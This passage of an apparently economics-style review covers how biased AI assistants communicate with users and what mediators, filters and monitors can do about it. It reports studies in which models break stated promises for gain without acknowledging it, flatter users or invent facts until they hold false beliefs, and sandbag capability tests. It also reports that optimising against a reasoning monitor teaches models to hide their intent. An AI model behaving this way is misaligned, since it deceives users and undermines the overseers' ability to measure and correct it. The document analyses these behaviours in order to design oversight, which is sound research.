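
*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, such as one about sharing a fishery. Each model saw a public announcement of what it and the other players would do, then chose its action privately. Models departed from their own announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. In games with two options, they took more than 70 per cent of the opportunities to gain by doing so. They rarely acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

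The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen the plans they abandoned. Even so, the contrast with the Crawford–Sobel experiment is large. Models that effectively revealed a fact even though this lowered their payoff readily abandoned a stated plan when doing so raised it. A mediator that relies on a model to follow a recommendation, as in the price-setting example, may therefore need to give the model stronger incentives than a mediator that only needs a truthful report.

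Talk can still help when models meet repeatedly. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. With messages, players changed their action between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time, down from 63.8 per cent without them, and average payoffs rose in all four games.

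Much of the improvement came from two models that had switched actions in more than 90 per cent of rounds, often even when one action was always better. The messages may simply have interrupted this pattern. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) had reported a similar effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, largest for the most erratic models.

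*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that models also mislead each other in a repeated game about managing shared resources. Agents often bluffed about their intentions but almost never committed the most harmful kind of deception, which the researchers call backstabbing. The risk of retaliation may have deterred them. That deterrent would be weaker for an assistant whose users never learn whether its advice was good.

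### An experiment with a noisy channel

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a mediator or a noisy channel between a biased language model and the receiver of its advice. The existing benchmark would need only modest changes to test this.

The bias should be 1/4, where noise can help most. The prompt should tell the model that the user knows the bias, and give it two messages, "low" and "high", along with the user's current response to each. After the model has sent messages for 200 states, the experimenter works out the user's best response to each message, updates the prompt and runs another round. In half of the runs, the channel changes "high" to "low" one time in ten, and both the model and the user know this.

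Suppose the model starts by saying "high" whenever the state is above 1/2. If it is strategic, the dividing line should then move as follows (own calculations):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10% noise | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Without noise, the line halves each round and the messages soon convey almost nothing, whereas with noise it settles at 1/6. If the model is honest and ignores its bias, the line should stay at 1/2 in both versions, and noise would raise the user's loss from 0.021 to 0.032. If the model is strategic and both sides reach equilibrium, about 200 messages in each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the predicted gain (own calculations).

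A second version should let the model write free-form messages, because choosing between two labels may prompt it to reason strategically. It should also include models trained against a receiver that adapts, since they are the most likely to become vague without being told how. It could also replace the calculated responses with those of real people.

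## Oversight and filtering layers between assistant and user

Companies often put software between a model and its users, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers, a program that shortens long ones, or a second model that checks them. Most of these layers exist to catch errors or enforce a policy. To work as a mediator, and so get more out of a biased assistant than direct talk would, a layer has to meet four conditions:

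1. Its rule is fixed, and both sides know it. A layer that decides case by case has no reason to garble a message it has already read.
2. The assistant's behaviour responds to the rule. In practice, either the developer trains the assistant with the layer in place, or the assistant works out for itself what the layer will do to its messages.
3. The user interprets messages in light of the rule.
4. Nothing goes around the layer. If the user can also see the original answer, the garbled one no longer matters.

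### Why training has to include the layer

Suppose the shopping assistant has a bias of b = 1/4, and its developer has trained it for several rounds against users who adjust to what it says. It now says "low" when the state is below 0.03 and "high" otherwise. The user's loss is 0.076, only slightly below the 0.083 they would have with no advice.

The platform then adds the best noisy channel for this bias, which turns one "high" in ten into "low". If the assistant doesn't change, the loss rises to 0.082, because the channel has only removed information. But users who know about the channel now respond to "low" by buying 0.39 instead of 0.02, so the assistant loses much less by saying it. If the developer resumes training, the assistant says "low" in more states until its dividing line settles at 1/6, and the loss falls to 0.0625 (own calculations).

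A layer improves communication only if the assistant changes what it says in response. Adding one to an already trained model therefore can't help unless the model anticipates the layer, for example because its prompt describes the rule and it reasons about how users will respond. Current models reveal most of their information even when, in theory, they should be vague, so adding noise would probably make their communication worse.

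### Four kinds of layer

A filter that receives only the assistant's message and either blocks it or lets it through is a mediator that only censors, so it can't improve on direct talk with a strategic assistant. It can still protect users from harmful content, which is a separate benefit.

A filter can do more if it has information that the message lacks. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) proposes using probes, which read a model's internal activity, to detect sycophancy while the model is still reasoning. The signs cluster early, 5 to 15 per cent of the way through the reasoning, so a system could flag the answer or restart it with a different prompt. Flagging gives the user extra information and restarting replaces the message, but neither changes what the assistant's training rewarded.

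A rewriter or summarizer with a fixed rule can remove a predictable slant, which helps even users who take every answer literally. But if the developer then trains the assistant on how users respond to the rewritten answers, the assistant will learn to exaggerate more, and the correction will stop working. Unlike a rewriter, a randomizer works only if the assistant adapts to it.

If the rewriter is a language model, its summaries may vary from one run to the next. This adds noise, but nobody has chosen the amount or the direction, and both affect whether noise helps.

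A coarsener, which might replace exact scores with "good" or "poor", can't improve on direct talk unless it also adds randomness.

A second model that adds its own assessment can help immediately if it has information about the state. Suppose it reports only whether the state is above or below 1/2. At a bias of 1/4, a second model that is right 79 per cent of the time helps the user as much as the best mediator, even when the assistant conveys nothing (own calculation). If the second model receives only the assistant's message, it can explain a known slant to an inexperienced user, but it adds nothing for a user who already allows for that slant.

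| Layer | Assistant doesn't adapt | Developer trains the assistant with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees only the message | Removes information, some of it harmful | No better than direct talk |
| Rewriter with a fixed rule | Can correct a constant slant | Assistant offsets the correction |
| Randomizer | Removes information | Can make a strategic assistant more informative |
| Second model with its own knowledge | Adds information | Can reduce the slant or create a new one |

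### How checking can create a slant

The last entry in the table comes from *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), which models how a company responds to being checked. The company advertises how reliable its AI model is. The user doesn't know whether the AI model is equally reliable on their own topic, and the company wants them to think it is. During training, the company decides how the AI model's answers will depend on the AI model's best estimates, and the user knows this policy.

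A reliable model gives its evidence a lot of weight, so its answers are often far from what the user already believed. A less reliable model should stay closer to the user's belief, but that would reveal its lower reliability. The company therefore has a reason to make it sound bolder than it should.

No pattern of checking makes truthful answers the company's best policy. If users check all answers equally often, the best policy is to exaggerate. Suppose a model as good as advertised would give new evidence a weight of 0.8 and the user's prior belief a weight of 0.2, but on this topic the model's evidence justifies only equal weights. If nobody checks, the company does best to push answers 26 per cent farther from the user's belief than the model's own estimate is. If users check every answer, the figure is still 9 per cent (own calculations).

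People may check an answer only when it surprises them. Checks hurt a less reliable model because its answers tend to be farther from the truth, so the company training it wants fewer checks. Cheng and Reshidi show that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, every optimal policy moves some answers towards what the user already believes, even though the company isn't rewarded for agreement itself. A fact-checking layer that investigates only answers the user disputes could create sycophancy in the same way if the company trained its model with that layer in place.

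*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that optimising a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. Although a mediator needs the model to be trained to respond to its rule, a developer may therefore have good reason to keep some monitors out of training.

### A user who knows about the slant

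Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation to test how much it helps to tell users that a chatbot may be sycophantic. The simulated user starts out undecided about a claim that is in fact true, such as that vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of the claim asserts it 70 per cent of the time.
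2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random. If it is being sycophantic, it says whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent the fact.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The main variable is the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. The researchers tested eleven levels of this share, running 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

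A naive user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, almost never spirals if that assumption is correct. The rate of spiralling is significantly higher when the chatbot is sycophantic in one round out of ten, and it reaches 50 per cent when the chatbot is always sycophantic. Each fact changes the user's odds by a factor of only 1.5, but a user who sees twelve more facts for the falsehood than against it becomes 99 per cent sure of it (own calculation).

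Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot supports it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a fact picked at random. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, then once the user's belief in the truth falls below about 29 per cent, the user states the false opinion so often that the next fact will probably support it (own calculation).

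An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its responses but not how often it is sycophantic, and estimates this during the conversation. Informed users spiral much less often. When the chatbot invents facts, they spiral significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot only if between 10 and 50 per cent of rounds are sycophantic. Sycophancy above that level is easy to detect. A chatbot that sticks to true facts misleads informed users more than one that invents them. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces.

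The remaining risk is small in this model. An informed user's chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible (own calculation). The "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title include naive users, who reason perfectly from a wrong assumption and account for the worst results. Still, Chandra and colleagues note that even a very slight increase in risk can be dangerous when a chatbot has a huge number of users.

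### What people do with slanted advice

Real users seem to make some allowance for sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing and giving to others. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the advice to drive those choices apart.

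When the researchers prompted the AI to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it didn't push them apart compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann read this as evidence that users discount the flattery they are used to but react to anything beyond it. People who used AI less often also converged less.

When a layer changes the slant of an assistant's answers, users may need to know about the change to benefit fully from it. For example, if a new filter removed flattery without notice, experienced users might keep discounting the answers and give too little weight to advice that had become accurate.

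Warnings can also make people discount what an AI says too much. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a misconception they held about economic policy with ChatGPT. Telling participants that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less effective at correcting the misconception.

Another option is to limit the information the assistant receives about the user, since it can't lean towards an opinion it has no information about. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which 160 American users asked the same questions before the November midterms with ChatGPT's memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The results are preliminary and the shift is small, but switching memory off reduced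 the slant without retraining. A layer that removed the user's view from a question before passing it on might have a similar effect, but it would also remove context the assistant needs for a useful answer.

### When sophisticated users get worse messages

A user who correctly adjusts for an assistant's slant may still learn less, because the assistant can respond to the user's sophistication. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user thinks they are. The AI therefore slants its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

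Sophisticated users can filter out the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less than they would from an impartial adviser because the AI also makes its messages depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake the AI's accommodation of their views for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. Greater sophistication helps people interpret a given message, but it can also lead the AI to send worse messages. By contrast, people who are better informed about the issue receive more informative and less tilted advice.

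In this model, the distortion matters most when people's preferences conflict with their prior beliefs. It is milder when the two align, contrary to the usual worry about echo chambers.

The model also offers a way to test a layer when nobody knows the right answer. A researcher can vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately to work out how strongly the AI's advice responds to the facts. Running this test with and without the layer would show whether the layer made the assistant more informative or only changed its tone.

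### The Epistemic Mediator

In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) propose an "Epistemic Mediator" for sycophantic chatbots. It addresses a different problem from the other mediators because the sender is the user and the hidden information is why they are asking. For example, two people might tell a chatbot that they think a neighbour is watching them. One, a "growth-seeker", wants to find out whether it is true, while the other, a "validation-seeker", wants agreement. The chatbot, as the receiver, treats them alike because they send the same message.

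The mediator separates growth-seekers from validation-seekers by adding *friction*, or resistance to the user's view. Accepting an amount of friction F lowers a growth-seeker's payoff by 0.2F and a validation-seeker's by 0.8F. If the conversation has value v to the user, only growth-seekers accept friction between 1.25v and 5v, so whether a user accepts it reveals their type.

In the simulation, the program applies friction by changing the user's belief directly. When the user is becoming certain too fast, the program moves the belief 30 per cent of the way back to even odds. A growth-seeker accepts the change, and a validation-seeker undoes 60 per cent of it. A belief held with 95 per cent confidence would fall to 81.5 per cent for a growth-seeker and 89.6 per cent for a validation-seeker (own calculation). Once the program's estimate that a user is resisting is high enough, it restores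 an earlier, less certain belief.

Without intervention, 53.6 per cent of simulated users became more than 90 per cent sure of the claim. Friction alone lowered this to 16.6 per cent, and friction with restored beliefs to 9.0 per cent. In Beaumaster and Schrater's simulations, 0.8 per cent of growth-seekers spiralled, compared with 38.7 per cent of validation-seekers.

That difference results largely from the assumption that validation-seekers undo 60 per cent of each correction (their "resistance"). If they undo 30 per cent, the difference is 1.8-fold, and if they undo 90 per cent, it is more than 300-fold. The growth-seekers' rate also drops from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent when the validation-seekers' resistance rises from 50 to 60 per cent, although the equation for growth-seekers doesn't include resistance. With the 5.8 per cent rate, the difference would be about sevenfold (own calculation).

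The simulated users follow these equations and never decide whether to accept friction, so the simulation doesn't test whether people would reveal their type. Even with the difference built in, the program identified users' types correctly only 55.5 per cent of the time.

A further test used GPT-4o as the chatbot, with a prompt that encouraged sycophancy, but the users were still simulated. About four in ten of its answers neither supported nor contradicted the user, and the results depend on how the researchers counted them:

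| Share of users who spiral | Unclear answers count as agreement | Unclear answers don't count as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 55.8% |
| Friction | 47% | 0% |
| Friction and restored beliefs | 16.5% | 37% |

Restoring beliefs looks better than friction alone in one column and much worse in the other. In the more favourable column, the average user still ended up 82 per cent sure of the claim. This passes the test for whether learning had survived, which only requires that the average not be close to 50 per cent. GPT-4o caused almost no spirals with an ordinary prompt.

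A real chatbot can challenge a user's belief, but it can't read that belief exactly or restore it to what it was last week. A trial with people would have to show that friction changes minds and that those who resist it are looking for validation. Some of those who resist may be right, and Beaumaster and Schrater acknowledge that friction could suppress accurate beliefs as well as false ones. The program also leaves the chatbot's own incentives unchanged.

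### Asking an AI about its aims and abilities

A mediator's rule depends on the assistant's bias, which a designer may not know. Bergemann and colleagues study what a designer can learn by asking an AI about its aims and abilities. Their "reports" include test results that determine how much freedom the AI gets, so an AI might deliberately do badly on a test (*sandbagging*).

If a capable AI can hide an ability but an incapable one can't fake it, then a revelation principle like the one for mediators holds. A designer therefore need only consider rewards and restrictions under which the AI reports honestly and then follows instructions.

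Whether honest reporting helps the designer depends on how bias and ability are related. Suppose the AI now chooses the purchase itself, up to a limit the user sets. If the AI's bias b is known, the best limit is 1 − b. Suppose also that the AI is equally likely to be weak, and unable to choose anything above 0.8, or strong, and able to go up to 1.

If the weak AI has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, the best limits are 0.6 and 0.9. To get the higher limit, the strong AI proves its ability by passing a test that the weak one can't pass. The user does as well as if they already knew which AI they had.

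If the biases are the other way round, the user would like to hold the strong AI to 0.6 and let the weak one go up to 0.8. But the strong AI would then fail the test on purpose. The user can do no better than to ignore the test and set a limit of 0.71 for both (own calculation). Asking is also futile if every AI has the same abilities and only the biases differ, because any of them can then claim to have any bias. (This result requires that the biases aren't too large.)

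How much rewards can elicit from the AI also depends on what the designer can measure. A designer who will eventually learn the true state can reward accurate predictions and so elicit everything the AI knows about that state, whatever the AI's aims. Rewards can't elicit anything if the designer can measure neither the state nor the AI's actions.

When nobody can check the truth, a designer can sometimes use several AIs to check one another. In an example by Bergemann and colleagues, each of two AIs has seen either strong or weak evidence. An AI with strong evidence thinks there is a two in three chance that the other's is strong, and one with weak evidence is certain that the other's is strong. The designer treats each report as a prediction of the other AI's report and scores its accuracy. An AI with strong evidence scores 5/9 on average if it is honest and 3/9 if it lies, while one with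 weak evidence scores 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. If the rewards for a higher score are large enough, they outweigh any benefit from lying.

The method requires the designer to know what each kind of AI believes about the others and to be able to make rewards as large as necessary. Honesty is only one possible equilibrium, so the result doesn't rule out AIs lying together. There is some evidence that the idea works in practice. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026) in which training on peer scores restored most of the accuracy a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive.

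### How much control to give a monitor

The same paper compares three powers that a designer could give to a monitor that knows the AI's bias but not the state. It could approve or reject the AI's involvement, restrict which actions the AI may take, or set the AI's rewards. Approval doesn't change how the AI acts once it has permission. Restrictions change what it can do, and rewards change what it wants to do. The table adds the best mediator for an AI that only gives advice (own calculations from the formulas in the paper and the limit b(1 − b)/3):

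| User's loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises through the best mediator | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| AI acts, monitor approves or rejects | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| AI acts, monitor restricts actions | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.075 |
| AI acts, monitor sets rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the AI's bias is small, the user does better by letting the AI decide than by taking its advice through any mediator, because the AI then uses everything it knows. This requires the user to commit to not overruling the AI, which may be unwise when a single mistake could do serious harm.

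These figures assume an unbiased monitor. A biased monitor will also use any extra power for its own ends. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the AI has a bias of either 0.3 or zero. Approval is best for the user if the chance of a biased AI is below 9 per cent, and control over rewards is best if it is above 12 per cent. In between, it is best to let the monitor restrict actions (own calculation).

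Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can avoid this trade-off by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schemes, one for each possible bias of the AI. If the monitor picks the wrong scheme, the AI will sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes, so any monitor whose bias is within a known bound picks the right one, and the AI does exactly what the user wants. This result relies on the AI responding precisely to its rewards, which is far from guaranteed with current training methods.

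### Costs for the user

Even a mediator that works as intended makes some users worse off. With the best noisy channel at a bias of 1/4, one user in twelve gets a "low" that should have been a "high". These users lose 0.169 on average, compared with 0.065 if they had received no advice (own calculations).

For small purchases, people might accept this risk, since the errors average out over time. The risk is much harder to justify in medicine or law. If the state is how much treatment a patient needs, one patient in twelve would be told they need little when they need more, and two patients with the same condition could receive different advice. A patient may never face a similar decision again, so later gains wouldn't make up for the harm. In these fields, a second opinion from someone who can check the facts is usually better than adding noise.

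Users may also feel entitled to know how a layer changes what they read. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends that systems explain how their prompts, reward models and safety guidelines shape conversations. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes guidance that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Beaumaster and Schrater want chatbots to tell users when software is monitoring how their beliefs change.

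A mediator can satisfy a right to know the rule it uses to alter messages, and mediation works only if users know that rule. But the mediator can't tell users whether it altered a particular message, because they would then ignore the altered ones and the assistant would go back to exaggerating. A platform could reveal the original message after a final, one-off purchase without affecting the assistant's incentives. A patient who learned that a message had been altered could usually still change treatment, so disclosure would affect the assistant's incentives.

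## AI agents that shop, negotiate and pass messages for people

Personal AI agents that compare products, write to sellers and place orders are now in wide use. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes Amazon's Buy for Me, which can order tens of millions of products from merchants outside Amazon's store, and Meta's Muse, which researches products and buys them once the user approves.

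These agents stand between a user and a seller, but unlike a neutral mediator, they work for one side. Much of what they do isn't communication. An agent can save its user money by searching more shops, remembering a deadline or bargaining harder, even if nobody becomes more honest. A gain from using an agent is therefore evidence for mediation only if the gain comes from better messages.

### Savings from an agent that acts

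In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each seller listed a daily rate near $70, below its cost of $80, and made up the difference through two charges in the small print. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was an add-on of up to $12, which the contract included unless someone cancelled it online before a deadline.

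Half of the 200 renters in each market received an assistant. In the main version, the assistant could cancel the add-on for renters who had approved its plan. In another, it could only give advice and set reminders. The researchers ran each market with and without assistants, and with sellers that could or couldn't change their terms, to separate the assistants' direct effect from the sellers' response.

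Across thirty markets, renters with assistants spent $13.70 less per day while sellers kept their old terms. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. Sellers cut the hidden charges but raised the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered about 55 per cent of the fee revenue they had lost. Of the remaining saving, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from bookings that would otherwise have failed. Without an assistant, renters failed to book a car on 15 per cent of days and paid $120 for taxis instead.

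People without assistants could pay for these savings, since a higher daily rate applies to everyone. A forecast based on simpler, rule-following agents put this extra cost at $3.60 a day. In the language-model markets it was $0.38, with a margin of error of $0.94. The first ten markets showed an extra cost of $1.71, plus or minus $1.61, but the next twenty showed none.

The result also depends on how heavily sellers rely on hidden charges. In a variant with a different model in every role, sellers imposed few hidden charges to begin with, and people without assistants saved $4.70 a day.

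Huang and Xiao conclude that assistants help by acting for renters rather than by informing them. Renters without assistants opened the terms on 83 per cent of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel it for them, the figure was 97 per cent.

But advice alone raised timely cancellation to 93 per cent. In the ten markets that tested both versions, renters with advisers saved $8.10 a day and those whose assistants could act for them saved $4.20, though the margins of error overlap. These renters seem to have needed a plan and a reminder, and an honest adviser can supply both. Real people might also gain more from the information itself, because at most 1 per cent of shoppers opened such terms in field tracking.

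The sellers' own messages became somewhat more informative. With assistants in the market, sellers dropped both hidden charges about a fifth of the time, compared with almost never before, so the advertised rate came closer to the full price. This happened because hidden charges became less profitable once assistants helped renters avoid them, not because a mediator altered any messages. Sellers can also respond by making cancellation harder. When renters had to cancel by phone, only 13 per cent of those with assistants cancelled in time.

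### Prices when an agent chooses perfectly

AI shopping can change prices even if sellers hide nothing. Guo and colleagues model three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them, and shoppers without AI compare only those two. They give too much weight to whichever attribute differs proportionally more between them, which in equilibrium is price.

In this model, an AI assistant considers all three products and shows each shopper the best two, but the shopper still makes the same biased comparison. An AI agent instead picks the best product for the shopper.

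Suppose the products have qualities of 3, 1.5 and 1, and shoppers value a unit of quality at anything from $0 to $100. When they compare products themselves, they count only 65 per cent of the quality. If sellers have no costs, the model gives the following prices (own calculations):

| Arrangement | High quality | Middle quality | Low quality | Average shopper's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, platform hosts high and low | $70.91 | – | $11.82 | $86 |
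| No AI, platform hosts high and middle | $55.71 | $13.93 | – | $99 |
| AI assistant | $52.50 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $102 |
| AI agent | $80.77 | $11.54 | $3.85 | $86 |

The agent never makes a mistake, yet shoppers do no better with it than without AI, and worse than with the assistant. Without AI, shoppers' focus on price forces the seller of the best product to charge less. The agent gives quality its full weight, so that seller can raise its price. The assistant lowers prices because it adds competition from a third product and leaves shoppers' bias toward price in place.

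However, an assistant doesn't always lower prices. The middle-quality product appears on the shortlists of both demanding and thrifty shoppers but has only one price. If shoppers undervalue quality more strongly, its seller may earn more by giving up the thrifty shoppers and charging the demanding ones more. On a platform that hosts the high- and middle-quality products, both prices then rise above what they would be without AI.

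Some shoppers can lose even when prices fall. For example, a shopper who values a unit of quality at $46 buys the best product for $70.91 on the platform that hosts the high- and low-quality products, and gains $67.09. The assistant then offers the same product for $52.50, next to the middle one for $7.50. The shopper would now gain $85.50 from the best product, but focuses on the middle product's much lower price, buys that one instead, and gains only $61.50. Fewer than one in a hundred shoppers in this example are in this position (own calculations).

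The assistant ranked the products truthfully, so truthful advice alone doesn't guarantee a good decision. But the model doesn't show how to make advice truthful, because its AI already knows every product's quality and every shopper's tastes. The model's effects all come from wider search, better choices and the sellers' response to them.

### How a buyer's agent reveals what its user would pay

A real agent has to learn its user's tastes from what the user says, and it may reveal them to the seller. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested this with 720 conversations about wireless headphones. The buyer's and seller's agents were both Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

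In half of the conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its customer but no dollar figure. The researchers wrote six descriptions, meant to represent customers whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. One customer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, and another was an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on a home stereo. In the other half, the agent had the maximum price itself and strict orders to keep it secret. Each agent took up to four turns, and then another copy of the model read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

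| True maximum | Average estimate, description | Average estimate, secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

For every extra dollar the customer would pay, the estimate rose on average by $1.00 if the agent had a description and by $0.21 if it had a secret budget. The agents revealed what their customers would pay mainly through how they shopped. The student's agent hesitated over a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99. When the researchers removed every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar.

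In theory, if the seller can set the price afterwards, a buyer's direct statements about how much they would pay should convey nothing, because every buyer would claim they could pay only a little. These agents revealed what the buyer would pay anyway, just as language models in the Crawford–Sobel game disclosed more than they would in any equilibrium. Here the extra information could hurt the user by letting the seller charge more.

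Suppose the six customers are equally common and the seller has no costs. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it can earn at most $100 per customer, for example by charging $150. If it instead charges each customer three quarters of the average estimate for their description, it earns $177 per customer, and the average customer's gain falls from $92 to $32 (own calculations). The seller in the experiment couldn't do this because it had a fixed price list and could offer only small discounts.

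Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction in the agent's prompt can prevent the leak, because the agent reveals its customer just by representing them well. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they never told an agent with a customer description to hide anything or to shop like an average customer. The researchers also assigned the "true" maximum prices themselves, and the same model played the buyer and made the estimates, so some of the accuracy may come from shared stereotypes.

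They propose several remedies but don't test them. One is an intermediary that turns the description into a generic request before it reaches the agent that talks to the seller. Like the best mediators in the theory, it would pass on a less precise version of what the sender knows, but to protect the sender rather than to encourage honesty. This privacy would make the recommendations less suitable for the user.

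### Bargaining through an agent

In a negotiation, an agent can help both sides by finding trades they would have missed. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model:

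- An *advisor* suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself.

Players could decline the help on any turn. The researchers measured a group's gains as a share of the most it could have earned. The groups without AI came from an earlier study and had reached 0.537.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
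| Change in the group's share | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Players who preferred it | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Completed trades proposed with AI help | 158 | 157 | 160 |
| Joint gain per trade, with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Completed trades proposed without AI help | 157 | 200 | 186 |
| Joint gain per trade, without AI help | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

(The remaining 21 per cent of players preferred no help.)

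Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it lost significance after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The comparison with an earlier study is also weaker evidence than a comparison with groups randomly assigned to play without AI would be.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. The AI tended to propose larger trades than people did, about 12 to 13 chips compared with 10. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often reducing it than increasing it. Only 31 per cent of those who consulted the coach revised their own offer. A delegate's offers went straight to the other players.

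This explanation fits the coach better than the advisor. Players completed nearly as many AI-assisted trades in advisor games as in delegate games, and those trades were nearly as good. About 88 per cent of the difference in total gains between advisor and delegate games came from trades that people proposed without AI help (own calculation). The researchers suggest that the delegates' offers raised the standard for everyone, but they acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play without AI help in delegate games.

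Other results also suggest that the filter doesn't fully explain the gain. The delegate groups' share was 0.621, higher than the 0.595 that AI agents reached in a simulation where they played only each other, even though people used the delegate for less than half of their offers. Some of the measured gain may therefore be chance. Speed could also have mattered, because the AI took about 11 seconds to respond and players had only 60 seconds for a proposal, so those with an advisor or coach had less time to use its help.

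If the delegate's advantage is real, it comes from better bargaining. Players saw each other's offers and short reasons for them, but the delegate didn't get them to reveal their values more honestly. The preference for the advisor would still matter when designing a mediator, because many players wanted to keep control and a mediator's recommendations achieve nothing if people override them.

### An assistant between coworkers

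*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) deals directly with honest reporting. In its model, a firm's AI assistant passes messages between two workers. Each worker knows whether local conditions call for an increase or a decrease in activity. The assistant knows θ, the size of the change that would be best for the firm.

The workers don't fully share the firm's aims. In this example, a "keen" worker wants a change of θ + 1 and a "cautious" one wants θ − 1. Workers also lose if their actions differ from each other's, and this counts for 20 per cent of their loss. The assistant first announces something about θ. The workers then send each other reports, which the assistant forwards unchanged, and each worker chooses an action.

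Workers have a reason to exaggerate because a coworker who hears their target moves only part of the way towards it. With these numbers, each would ideally like the coworker to believe that their target was six times as large as it is. But the only lie available to a cautious worker is to claim to be keen:

| | θ = 1.1 | θ = 1.2 | θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious worker's target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
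| What they want the coworker to believe | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Belief if they tell the truth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Belief if they claim to be keen | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

(Own calculations.)

At θ = 1.1, honesty is better because the lie overshoots, but at θ = 1.3 the lie comes closer to what the worker wants. The two are equally good at θ = 1.2. If workers know that θ is above 1.2, cautious ones therefore can't credibly reveal their preferences, although both kinds of worker still report local conditions honestly.

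The firm can get more honesty from workers by having the assistant reveal less about θ. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from 1.01 to 1.35, and half of all workers are keen. The firm does best if the assistant announces θ exactly when it is below 1.10 or above 1.30, and otherwise says only that it is between those values. Workers who hear the vague announcement expect θ to be 1.2, so cautious ones are just willing to be honest. The firm accepts actions that fit the project slightly less well in exchange for better coordination among workers when θ is between 1.2 and 1.3.

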